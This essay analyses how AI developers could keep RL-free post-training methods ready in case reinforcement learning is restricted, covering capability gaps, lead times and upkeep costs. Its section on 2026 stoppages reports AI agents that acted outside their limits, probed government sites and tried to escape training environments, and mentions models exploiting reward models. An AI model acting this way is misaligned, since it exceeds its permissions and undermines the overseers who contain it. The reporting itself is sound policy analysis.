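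The other change dealt with a weakness in the loss itself. DPO's loss depends only on how much the better response's log-probability changes relative to the worse one's. In the earlier example of DPO, the loss on a pair falls to 0.47 when the better response's log-probability rises by 2 and the worse one's falls by 3. It also falls to 0.47 if the better response's log-probability drops by 5 and the worse one's by 10. The model is then about 150 times less likely to write the better response, and the lost probability has gone to responses that no annotator compared.

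Meta therefore added the ordinary SFT loss on the better response, with a weight of 0.2. Ignoring any adjustment for length, this term lowers the total loss by 0.4 in the first case and raises it by 1.0 in the second, so training now favours the first.

The same weakness helps to explain over-optimisation, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse. Researchers first studied this in RL from human feedback (RLHF), where the model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that it and related methods also over-optimise, often before completing one pass through the training data. A laboratory using DPO as a fallback would therefore need something other than the training loss to decide when to stop. Meta reduced the risk by collecting new comparisons after each round, which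 a laboratory with only an archive of old comparisons couldn't do for a new model.

### Meta's return to RL

Meta changed its mind about RL more than once. According to *Llama 2*, the team used only rejection sampling in early rounds and then added PPO on top. Llama 3 dropped PPO, and Llama 4 brought online RL back. In 2026, Meta reported smooth gains from large-scale RL for its Muse Spark model. The share of training problems the model solved grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps.

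The change between Llama 3 and Llama 4 suggests that Meta expected more from RL than from repeating its old recipe. Comparing the models doesn't isolate the difference between the two methods, because the base model, the data and the goals changed at the same time, and Meta doesn't seem to have published a version of Llama 4 post-trained without RL. Meta's complaint that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain" a model probably concerns models that are about to go through RL, which need to produce varied attempts. A lab that planned to stop after DPO might not mind the constraint.

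Meta had a successful full-size result for its recipe in July 2024, but by April 2025 it had judged a different one better for its next models. This is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to prove a fallback once and then rely on it, because even a full-size result can mislead about the next generation.

### When checking is easier than doing

The capability gap is the difference in capability between a model trained with a fallback method and the same model trained with outcome-based RL. To measure it directly, a developer would have to train the same frontier base model both ways, with equal effort, and publish both results. No developer seems to have done this, so estimates rest largely on arguments about what RL adds.

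In RLHF, RL has no more information about what people want than DPO does, because the reward model learns from the same comparisons and the answers it scores come from the model itself. To explain why RL can still do better, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proposed that its advantage comes from tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A simple checker is easier to learn from limited data than a complete method of solving the problem. RL can then search for a way of answering that the checker scores highly, whereas DPO and SFT have to learn how to answer directly from the examples.

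For example, someone can learn to check a finished sudoku grid in a minute, but could study dozens of completed grids and still be poor at solving new ones. If they can make attempts and check each one, they can improve without any more examples. In outcome-based RL, the developer often doesn't need to learn the checker, because a program's tests or a known answer already provide it.

On this view, the gap should be small for tasks where writing a good answer is about as easy as recognising one, and large for proofs and long programs. Rejection sampling also uses a checker, so developers who were still allowed to run repeated rounds of it would keep much of RL's advantage. They would lose that advantage under a rule against selecting any data by outcome.

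The newest controlled experiment, by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, supports part of this view. RL taught the model which method suits each arithmetic puzzle. It also made the model more accurate in applying a method it already had, but only when the RL puzzles were harder than those in the SFT data. RL on puzzles of similar difficulty didn't improve performance on harder ones. A fallback's capability gap may therefore depend on whether people can still supply demonstrations at the limit of the model's ability. The experiment didn't test whether SFT on harder puzzles would have worked as well, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL itself.

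Clean comparisons may also be getting rarer. In a survey of applied work from 2023 to 2025, Jiang and colleagues found a rapid shift towards pipelines that combine SFT and RL. Researchers who use both have less reason to find out how well SFT alone would have worked.

### Is RL a poor use of compute?

Ord's essay gives a reason to expect a smaller gap, at least outside the subjects that developers train on with RL. He compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RL. In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction, which he estimates provides about 3 bits of new information per token late in training. In outcome-based RL, the model may generate 10,000 tokens before it receives a success-or-failure signal, which carries at most 1 bit. For an agent that generates a million tokens per task, the limit is a millionth of a bit per token. Ord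 puts the overall loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Even 1 bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This equals 1 at a success rate of 50% but only 0.14 at 2%, since failure is then what everyone expects.

By the same count, SFT on a 10,000-token demonstration could provide up to 30,000 bits. Ord suspects that the small amount of information RL provides makes models very good at the tasks they train on without improving them much at others. If so, a fallback model would be clearly worse than its RL-trained counterpart at mathematics, programming and other common subjects of RL, but close to it in most other areas.

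Ord lists several objections to his own argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Developers can also score partial success, which provides more than one bit per attempt. Finally, some bits are more useful than others. For example, learning whether a program works is nearly always more useful than learning the exact wording of a careless forum comment.

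The arithmetic puzzles strongly support this last objection. The most useful thing the model learned was which of two methods to use for each of two kinds of puzzle. That takes only two bits to write down, yet without it the model chose its method at random. A long demonstration contains thousands of bits, but many of them concern phrasing and don't help solve anything.

Despite its inefficiency, RL has also needed little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so giving up RL would have freed very little compute for anything else. The share has probably risen since, as RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. In Meta's results for Muse Spark, performance kept improving as RL went on, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain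 of the same size takes several times as many steps as the last.

Ord's comparison also favors some fallback methods much more than others. Rejection sampling learns from the same pass-or-fail result as RL, so it has the same limit on information per attempt. DPO gets at most one bit from each comparison, though Llama 3's preference responses averaged only 284 tokens, so a pair averaged fewer than 600. Only SFT on outside demonstrations and distillation avoid the limit, and both need a person or model that can already do the task.

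These arguments suggest that the gap is small for conversation, writing and short factual questions, and modest at first for mathematics and programming if developers may still use RL-trained teachers. The gap is probably large for agents that work for many hours and are trained without such teachers or selection by outcome. These are inferences, and the last is the least certain because no one has published a full-size run without RL that trained a model for that kind of work.

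## How much time preparation saves when a switch is demanded

A fallback method that produces a somewhat weaker model may still be valuable if it produces one quickly. Lead time is the wait from the demand for a switch to a usable model. A developer can do some of the steps involved at the same time, so preparing for a step in advance shortens the wait only if that step would have held up other work.

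### Five steps and the longest chain

The developer first chooses a method. It has to work out what the restriction still allows and run small trials of the candidates. It can then produce the training data, by commissioning worked solutions, collecting comparisons between responses, or sampling the model's own attempts and filtering them. Meanwhile, other staff can adapt the base model, which may mean searching for a new learning rate or adding a short stage of pretraining. The large run needs both the data and the adapted model, so it starts when the slower of the two is ready. Evaluation and safety testing come last. If $t$ is the time each step takes, the lead time is

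$$L = t_{\text{choose}} + \max(t_{\text{data}},\, t_{\text{adapt}}) + t_{\text{run}} + t_{\text{test}}.$$

The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks in a project. The table applies the formula to three teams, using illustrative numbers of weeks. The first team has done nothing in advance. The second finished a recipe and a dataset two or three years ago and has not used them since. The third trained a frontier-sized model with its fallback method within the past year.

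| Step | No preparation | Shelved reserve | Recently run at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the method | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Produce the data | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Adapt the base model | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Large run, with its stops and repairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Evaluation and safety testing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Lead time** | **38** | **23** | **14** |

The shelved reserve saves 15 weeks and the recently used one saves 24. The team with recent practice also adapts the base model three weeks faster than the unprepared team, but this doesn't affect its lead time because getting the data ready takes longer. If the unprepared team had all its data ready on the first day, it would save 12 weeks instead of 16, because the large run would then have to wait four weeks for the base model.

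Data production is the longest step for the unprepared team because good data take a lot of trial and error. Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* describes OpenThoughts 3, a June 2025 project that trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with SFT alone. Its developers ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build the dataset, even though they could copy solutions from an existing reasoning model. A team without such a model would probably need longer.

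Testing takes six weeks for every team in the table, since practice in training a model does little to speed up outside testers. Some of the testing can overlap with the large run. OpenAI gave outside testers unfinished versions of its first reasoning model from early August to mid-September 2024, while training continued. If three of the six weeks overlapped, all three lead times would fall by three weeks and the time saved by preparation would stay the same.

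Preparation also makes failure less likely, which the table leaves out. Suppose the unprepared team has a 50% chance of having to repeat its 10-week run, while the team with recent practice has a 10% chance of having to repeat its 4-week run. The expected lead time rises to 43 weeks for the unprepared team and 14.4 weeks for the practiced one, so the expected saving grows from 24 weeks to almost 29. AI agents now handle much of the troubleshooting for OpenAI's researchers, according to Fortune (2026). They would probably help an unprepared team most, which would reduce the saving.

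These figures depend on what counts as usable. A developer that fine-tuned its current model before running RL on it already has a crude fallback in the version it saved between the two stages. If the restriction covers only training, the developer can also keep selling its existing models. The fallback method becomes useful once it produces a better model than those, which will usually require a newer base model to make up for the missing RL.

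### When the base model has to be new

The table assumes that a suitable base model exists. The developer would have to pretrain another if the rule excluded base models trained on text from RL-trained models, or if the fallback worked through the pretraining data. If pretraining takes 26 weeks and starts on the day of the demand, the teams can choose their methods and produce their data in the meantime, but they can't adapt the new base model until pretraining finishes.

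The unprepared team has its data after 22 weeks and its adapted base model after 30, so pretraining now determines when the large run starts. The lead time is 46 weeks for the unprepared team, 42 for the team with the shelved reserve, and 37 for the team with recent practice. Preparation saves 4 and 9 weeks, compared with 15 and 24 before, because the teams can finish most of the work it covers while they wait for the base model.

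The saving shrinks less if the method needs data from the new model itself, as rejection sampling does. If half the data had to come from the new base model, the lead time would be 50 weeks without preparation, 43 with the shelved reserve (a saving of 7 weeks) and 37.5 with recent practice (a saving of 12.5).

A large developer might also be partway through training a new base model when the restriction arrived. With 10 weeks of pretraining left, the unprepared team would still need 38 weeks, because preparing its data would take longer than finishing the base model. The other two teams would need 26 and 21 weeks. The time saved by preparation therefore depends partly on how far along the developer is in pretraining.

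### How long real changes of method took

No developer seems to have published how long it took to move a frontier model from RL to an RL-free method. Some have made large changes toward RL or rebuilt their training systems, and the dates give a rough idea of how long such work takes.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first RLSlow results, mid-2023 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | About 14 months |
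| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 18 February 2025 | 29 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3, 29 April 2025 | 99 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 Think, 20 November 2025 | 10 months |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | About a year |

Pachocki recalls that OpenAI's RLSlow project first gave the company confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. The first release came 14 months after that result. This period excludes the research that led to the result, and the released product was still unfinished. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1-preview as a preview that accepted major trade-offs in cost and performance in return for better reasoning.

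Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* suggests that after news of the work leaked in November 2023, OpenAI spent the remaining time making the method stable and packaging the results. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but if it is right, about ten of the 14 months went into making a demonstrated method ready to use. A team whose fallback had worked only on small models might face similar work, though probably less of it, because SFT and DPO are simpler and better documented than large-scale RL was in 2023.

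Some of the delay may also have come from waiting for stronger base models. Lambert says several sources suggest that RL for reasoning became practical only with models from about 2024 onwards. Better preparation would not have removed that wait. A fallback could face the same problem if it needed a stronger base model than any developer had trained.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and Lambert calls it "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". But DeepSeek had introduced its RL algorithm, GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* earlier in 2024, so some of the work came before o1-preview. The 130 days measure how soon a well-prepared competitor released a comparable model, and may be a poor measure of how long the work took. Moonshot AI released Kimi 1.5 on the same day as R1, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek was just lucky, though both companies could have started well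 before they saw OpenAI's model.

R1's developers published their recipe, so the releases that followed are a better guide to how fast a team with good documentation can work. Open-Reasoner-Zero released data and code for similar training within a month. Qwen 3, whose larger models used a multi-stage pipeline like R1's, took 99 days. Olmo 3 Think took ten months, and Lambert, who worked on it, concedes that it was a bit late. He says other groups quickly reproduced the basics, but the refinements that lasted took a lot of tinkering.

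These figures probably make replication look easier than it is. They leave out teams that tried and failed, since those teams have no release date, and some of the successful teams may have been training reasoning models before R1 appeared. The successful teams were also moving to a method that promised better results, so management had good reason to give them staff and compute. A company that expected a restriction to end soon might give its fallback team much less of both.

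The year Meta took between Llama 4 and Muse Spark covers a much bigger change than a switch of post-training method, because Meta rebuilt its training stack before it released the new model. The year included pretraining, post-training and new software, so it doesn't show how long a change to post-training alone would have taken, or how much of the time went to the rebuilding. It does suggest that a switch could be slow if the fallback requires changes to the infrastructure that developers normally share between methods.

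Together, the dates make a lead time of several months plausible for an experienced developer. They don't confirm the number of weeks given in the worked example. We also can't tell from them how much of any team's speed came from preparation, because nobody ran the same project without it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did when RL stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their RL in 2026 after AI agents acted outside the limits set for them. These stoppages are a small test of whether developers turn to RL-free training when they can't use RL as usual.

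OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Smaller-scale training, other research and work on products continued throughout (Fortune, 2026).

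OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent the pause strengthening its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them.

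Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a narrower stoppage. The company paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks, for several weeks on unreleased models. During that time it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. By 31 August, most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. In April, before these incidents, Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs.

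Neither company reported switching to RL-free training in the meantime. Their posts describe better isolation, more monitoring and then a return to RL. Either company might have tried it privately, and OpenAI doesn't specify what its smaller-scale training involved. OpenAI credits Astra's improved conduct partly to changes in pretraining, but it used them together with RL.

The stoppages were too short for a switch. In the worked example, even the best-prepared team would spend four weeks choosing its method and producing data before its large run could begin, and OpenAI's two pauses of known length would both have ended by then.

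A fallback might not have been allowed to run. After the summer incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each workload individually. Rejection sampling on programming tasks needs code execution because a checker has to run the model's programs. The September pause also stopped internal use of the frontier models. SFT on a finished dataset might have been allowed under both limits, but testing the resulting agent would not have been.

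Staffing was another obstacle, because people who could have trained a fallback model were also in demand for the work that would let RL resume. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources towards safety during its August slowdown. Anthropic had earlier moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from pretraining and RL to safeguards.

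Suppose ten people need six weeks to make RL safe enough to restart. If four of them move to the fallback and the work divides evenly, the other six need ten weeks. The company has lengthened its pause by four weeks, and even with a recently used method it is still four weeks away from a finished fallback model.

### How the length of a restriction changes the value of a reserve

A team with lead time $L$ can use its fallback model for $\max(0, R-L)$ weeks of a restriction that lasts $R$ weeks. For the three teams, assuming that a suitable base model exists, this gives:

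| Length of restriction | Weeks of use, no preparation | Weeks of use, shelved reserve | Weeks of use, recently run at scale | Gain from recent practice, as a share of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 26 weeks | 0 | 3 | 12 | 46% |
| 38 weeks | 0 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| 1 year | 14 | 29 | 38 | 46% |
| 3 years | 118 | 133 | 142 | 15% |
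| 5 years | 222 | 237 | 246 | 9% |

If the restriction lasts only a few weeks, none of the teams finishes in time, and waiting takes fewer resources than switching. If it lasts between about three months and a year, preparation can determine whether the developer has a new model for much of that time or for none of it. In longer restrictions, preparation still saves 24 weeks, which is a shrinking share of the total.

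Over several years, the capability gap matters more than the start date. A developer that started five months late but found a much better way to train agents without RL would soon be ahead. It could also learn from what other developers published in the meantime, as the teams that followed R1 did.

Competition could make a late start more harmful than its share of the restriction period suggests. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a newsletter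 critical of Anthropic, quotes him as saying that holding back an earlier model from February to June probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

By that standard, 24 weeks is a lot. If a restriction applied only in the United States and Chinese developers continued at their usual pace, an unprepared American company could lose 38 weeks, or nearly nine months, before it had a new model. That might use up its entire lead. A company with recent practice would lose 14 weeks at first, though it would probably keep losing ground afterwards because of the capability gap. If the restriction applied to everyone, all the companies would be delayed, and preparation would mainly help those that had prepared more than their competitors.

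Developers will rarely know at the start how long a restriction will last. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that it has the same chance of ending in any week, however long it has already lasted. If it lasts $m$ weeks on average, a team that starts at once can expect to use its fallback model for

$$m\,e^{-L/m}$$

weeks. With an average of 8 weeks, this comes to 1.4 weeks for the team with recent practice and almost nothing for the unprepared team. With an average of 26 weeks, the figures are 15 and 6 weeks, and with an average of two years, they are 91 and 72. As a share of the average length, the gain from recent practice is 17%, 35% and 18%. The middle still gives the largest share, but preparation has some value even when most restrictions are short, because an occasional one will last much longer than expected.

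A developer unsure how long a restriction will last has reason to start by choosing a method and producing data, since both use far less compute than the large run. If the restriction ends after three weeks, the developer has lost little and is better prepared for the next one. A company facing repeated short pauses could make progress this way without ever finishing a fallback model. Such pauses may be realistic, since Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

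Fixed-length limits have so far been short. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build later ones, and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Even 90 days is slightly less than the shortest lead time in the worked example. Such a wait also doesn't forbid RL, so a developer wouldn't need to switch methods.

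Other proposals set no fixed length. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on how well a base model predicts text (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Developers would stay within a limit until they met a concrete safety milestone. His example is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

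An RL-free method wouldn't help a developer get past either kind of limit. If a rule caps capability, a model above the cap is forbidden no matter how the developer trained it. If a rule caps the quality of the base model, RL may be the most attractive way to improve a model that has reached the cap. Fallback methods are valuable only under limits that restrict RL itself, and most of the longest-lasting limits now under discussion restrict other things.

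### A sudden ban and a year's notice

When a ban takes effect without warning, preparation saves the full 24 weeks, because a team with recent practice has a new model after 14 weeks and an unprepared team has one after 38. If the developer learns about the ban $N$ weeks beforehand and starts work immediately, the wait after the ban takes effect shrinks to $\max(0, L-N)$ weeks, where $L$ is the number of weeks the team needs to produce the new model.

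With three months' notice, the unprepared team finishes 25 weeks late, the team with the shelved reserve 10 weeks late, and the team with recent practice one week late. With six months' notice, only the unprepared team is late, by 12 weeks. With a year's notice, all three finish in time. Even if they all need a new base model, the slowest takes 46 weeks and finishes six weeks early.

A year's notice therefore removes most of the time savings from keeping a reserve beforehand. While RL is still allowed, the developer could also train the same base model with RL and with the fallback, measure the capability gap, and use the comparison to improve its data. If the rule allowed existing teachers, the developer could spend part of the year training the best RL-based teacher it could.

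But notice helps only if the developer acts on it. A company that expected to win an exemption, or wanted to get the most out of RL before the deadline, might put off work on its fallback until the last few months. If the unprepared team waited until 13 weeks before the ban, it would be 25 weeks late despite a year's warning. A recipe finished too early might also need further work, because the developer could have a new base model by the time the ban began. The best time for a full-size trial would probably be soon after the developer got its last new base model before the deadline.

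Advance notice also creates a safety risk. If every developer spent a year trying to finish its RL before a deadline, they could produce the dangerous models that the ban was meant to prevent. Governments responding to an emergency would therefore have a strong reason to act without warning.

The reserve matters most when a restriction is both sudden and long, which may be uncommon. The RL stoppages of 2026 began abruptly but lasted days or weeks, while a permanent law would probably give companies some time to prepare. The most likely exception is an emergency pause that is repeatedly extended. Anthropic has said it will extend its pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and a pause on RL could be extended in the same way. A developer might wait through several extensions, each too short to justify a switch, and realize after six months that it should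 have started switching on the first day.

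## What upkeep would keep a reserve usable, and when it is worth the cost

A sudden, long restriction on outcome-based RL may never come, so a laboratory that wanted a fallback would have to keep one ready for years without needing it. The cheapest way to do this is to maintain the old code and data, which takes some staff time. The most expensive is to periodically train a frontier model without RL, which could cost tens of millions of dollars.

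### What each kind of upkeep preserves

The table compares four kinds of upkeep by showing which premises of the argument for a short shelf life each one addresses. Those premises concern unwritten know-how, forgetting, fit to particular base models, and the difference between small and large scale. The comparison is based on inference from the premises, not on trials of the four kinds of upkeep.

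| Upkeep | What the laboratory keeps | Premises it answers | Premises left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, code and data | Exact settings, datasets and past scores | Unwritten know-how, in part | Forgetting, fit to new base models, scale |
| A small run on every new base model | A recipe that suits current models, and a few people in practice | Fit to new base models, and some forgetting | Scale |
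| An occasional run at frontier scale | A team that has recently finished a large model without RL | All four, for one base model and date | Forgetting and poor fit, which return with time |
| RL-free stages in ordinary production | Daily practice with those stages at full size | Forgetting, fit and scale, for those stages | Unwritten know-how about finishing a model without RL |

A useful archive includes code, data, intermediate versions of the model (checkpoints) with their test scores, and notes on failed experiments. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that develops the OLMo models, publishes much of this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family that comes with its datasets, training code, logs and checkpoints from every stage.

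Ai2 had to refit its own recipes even though it had good records of them. It had developed its Tülu 3 recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 models before it post-trained OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher learning rates for SFT and DPO. The team also chose the settings for its 32-billion-parameter model separately from those for the smaller ones.

The laboratory would catch this kind of mismatch early by applying its RL-free recipe to the smallest model of each new generation and comparing the results with its archived scores. Most of these checks would probably find little. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Ai2's recipes had worked fairly easily on successive base models while the architecture changed only slightly.

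In March, Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model almost identical to Olmo 3 7B except that it combines the usual attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a running summary. The base model was better than its predecessor, but after post-training with the Olmo 3 recipe, the new model did better on knowledge and worse on extended reasoning. The best guess at Interconnects is that a sufficiently different student model needs different teacher models. Scores also dropped sharply unless the team turned off two speed optimisations in the software that runs the model. A laboratory that first encountered these problems after a restriction began could lose weeks to them.

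Running the fallback at frontier scale doesn't require extra pretraining, unless the fallback works by changing the pretraining data. The laboratory can take a base model it is about to train with RL and post-train a second copy without RL. It would then have a finished fallback model and a direct measurement of the capability gap between the two models.

Ordinary production maintains much of the skill at no extra cost, but the data also have to suit the later RL stage. Ettinger and colleagues say that their preference data both extended what the model could do after SFT and prepared it for RL. A developer could cheaply add to this by saving the model just before RL and running the full set of tests on it. The results would probably understate how well the fallback could perform, because nobody had tried to make that version as good as possible.

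### Open models as continuous practice

Developers of open models do publish versions from before RL. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, post-trained Meta's base models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters with SFT, then DPO, then outcome-based RL. The largest scored as follows:

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Average, excluding safety | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 76.3 | 63.4 | 30.4 |
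| Tülu 3 after DPO | 79.0 | 59.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 after RL | 80.0 | 67.3 | 51.4 |
| Meta's own finished model | 78.1 | 66.6 | 38.5 |

Before any RL, the model scored slightly higher than Meta's on average. An outside team had therefore matched Meta's post-training on a base model that was at frontier scale in 2024, which is evidence against the premise about unwritten know-how. The evidence is mild because the team used its own recipe and had developed it using these same tests.

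RL added one point to the average and more than seven to MATH. It was adding more by the time of Olmo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that RL improved on the DPO versions by 8 to 13 points in instruction following and 5 to 6 points in complex reasoning.

The Olmo 3 models have only 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of its first reasoning version, and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Its main pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens used about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a thirty-fifth of what Meta had used for Llama 3 405B the year before. Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one. This shows that a recipe can carry over from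 7 to 32 billion parameters, but that is a much smaller increase than going from there to a frontier model.

Other teams also still use SFT and DPO. Instella-MoE, a fully open model from September 2026, went through SFT, DPO and RL, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with checkpoints from each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the same three methods for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, but with DPO after RL. All of these pipelines use RL in producing the finished model.

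The largest models in Ai2's main language-model projects have also shrunk, from 405 billion parameters in Tülu 3 to 32 billion in Olmo 3 and 7 billion in Olmo Hybrid. Meta had paid for Tülu 3's pretraining. In October 2026, Ai2 announced new software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so Ai2 may train larger models again.

Staff losses affect open projects as well. Lambert, who brought the Tülu 3 team together, announces his departure in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He writes that he never got another big post-training project going after Olmo 3, and that fully open recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been and falling further behind. A frontier laboratory that relied on open models to maintain its fallback would have current software and a good supply of trained people, but would still lack a recent recipe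 for a model of its own size.

### What the RL-free stages cost

Morrison and colleagues provide unusually detailed figures for Olmo 3, in GPU-hours:

| Stage | Final runs for the 32B reasoning model | All Olmo 3 models, including experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18,070 | 299,635 |
| DPO | 661 | 67,269 |
| RL | 95,900 | 1,412,630 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the final SFT and DPO runs for the 32-billion-parameter model cost about $37,000. Including experiments, these stages cost about $730,000 for the whole model family, about 16 times as much as the family's final runs alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* offers a similar rule of thumb: developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. A laboratory that can reuse its recipe avoids most of this cost, so a small run to confirm that the recipe still works is good value.

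These figures leave out the compute used to prepare the training data. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of processor to generate synthetic data for SFT and DPO and to filter questions for RL. Those hours aren't directly comparable with the training hours, but a laboratory that needed new data for every rehearsal could easily spend more on the data than on the training.

SFT also takes a larger share of training compute than it used to. In OLMo 2, all post-training took between 0.3% and 0.5% of the training FLOPs, and SFT was about 3% of that, or roughly 0.01% of the total, according to *mSFT* (2026). For the large Olmo 3 reasoning model, SFT took about 1.5% of the GPU-hours in the final runs. The increase is far too large to be explained by the difference between FLOPs and GPU-hours. It probably happened because demonstrations of long reasoning contain many more tokens.

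These numbers allow only a rough guess at the cost of a rehearsal at frontier scale. If the frontier model used ten times as many parameters per token as the large Olmo 3 model, and its SFT and DPO data contained ten times as many tokens, the final runs would cost about 100 times as much, or $3.7 million. If the team also ran experiments at full size in the same proportion as Ai2 did, the total would be about $59 million. Most experiments can use small models, so the calculations below assume $20 million, including staff and data.

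### When upkeep pays

A simple test compares the yearly cost of upkeep, $C$, with its expected benefit:

$$C < p \cdot W \cdot V.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a restriction arrives in a given year, $W$ is the number of weeks that preparation saves, and $V$ is the value of having the fallback model a week sooner. This is an ordinary insurance calculation, and applying it to training methods is an inference.

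Two of these quantities are easy to overstate. Only restrictions that limit RL, arrive with little notice and outlast the lead time should count towards $p$. The forum post *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI* quotes his essay as saying that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and that broader interventions are required. This makes some kind of limit more likely, but a limit on scaling might not restrict RL. $V$ is only the gain over continuing to sell existing models. If a company earned $1 billion a week and a newer model would raise that by 1%, a week with it would be worth an extra $10 million.

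The example below takes its figures for weeks saved from the three teams in the previous section. The low case assumes that the developer also needs a new base model, which reduces the saving. For a recent full-size run, the example counts only the weeks saved beyond what a shelved reserve already saves.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a restriction | 1% | 10% |
| Value of a week | $10 million | $50 million |
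| Weeks saved by a shelved reserve | 4 | 15 |
| **Yearly value of the shelved reserve** | **$0.4 million** | **$75 million** |
| Further weeks saved by a recent full-size run | 5 | 9 |
| **Yearly value of the recent run** | **$0.5 million** | **$45 million** |

A laboratory could spend $0.3 million a year keeping its archive in order and trying its recipe on two new base models. One SFT and DPO run for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 2,700 GPU-hours, or $5,400. At that price, ten trials on each base model would cost a little over $100,000, leaving the rest for staff. This upkeep would be worth its cost even in the low case, though only just. A yearly full-size run at $20 million would be worth its cost in the high case, but in the low case it would cost 40 times what it is worth.

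Each estimate is a product of several assumptions, so the high estimates are about 100 or more times the low ones. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how likely a restriction is and how much a few weeks would matter commercially, so better data on forgetting would narrow it only slightly.

### How often to rehearse

The table treats the nine extra weeks as constant, but a full-size run becomes less useful as people leave and base models change. Suppose that this extra saving halves every year, which is close to what a factory would lose if it kept 95% of its experience each month. In the high case, the run is worth $45 million a year at first, and a developer that rehearses every $T$ years gets an average yearly net benefit, in millions of dollars, of

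$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\int_0^T 45\cdot 2^{-t}\,dt - 20\right) = \frac{64.9\,(1-2^{-T})-20}{T}.$$

| Time between rehearsals | Average yearly net benefit |
|---|---|
| 6 months | −$2.0 million |
| 1 year | $12.5 million |
| 18 months | $14.6 million |
| 2 years | $14.3 million |
| 3 years | $12.3 million |
| 5 years | $8.6 million |

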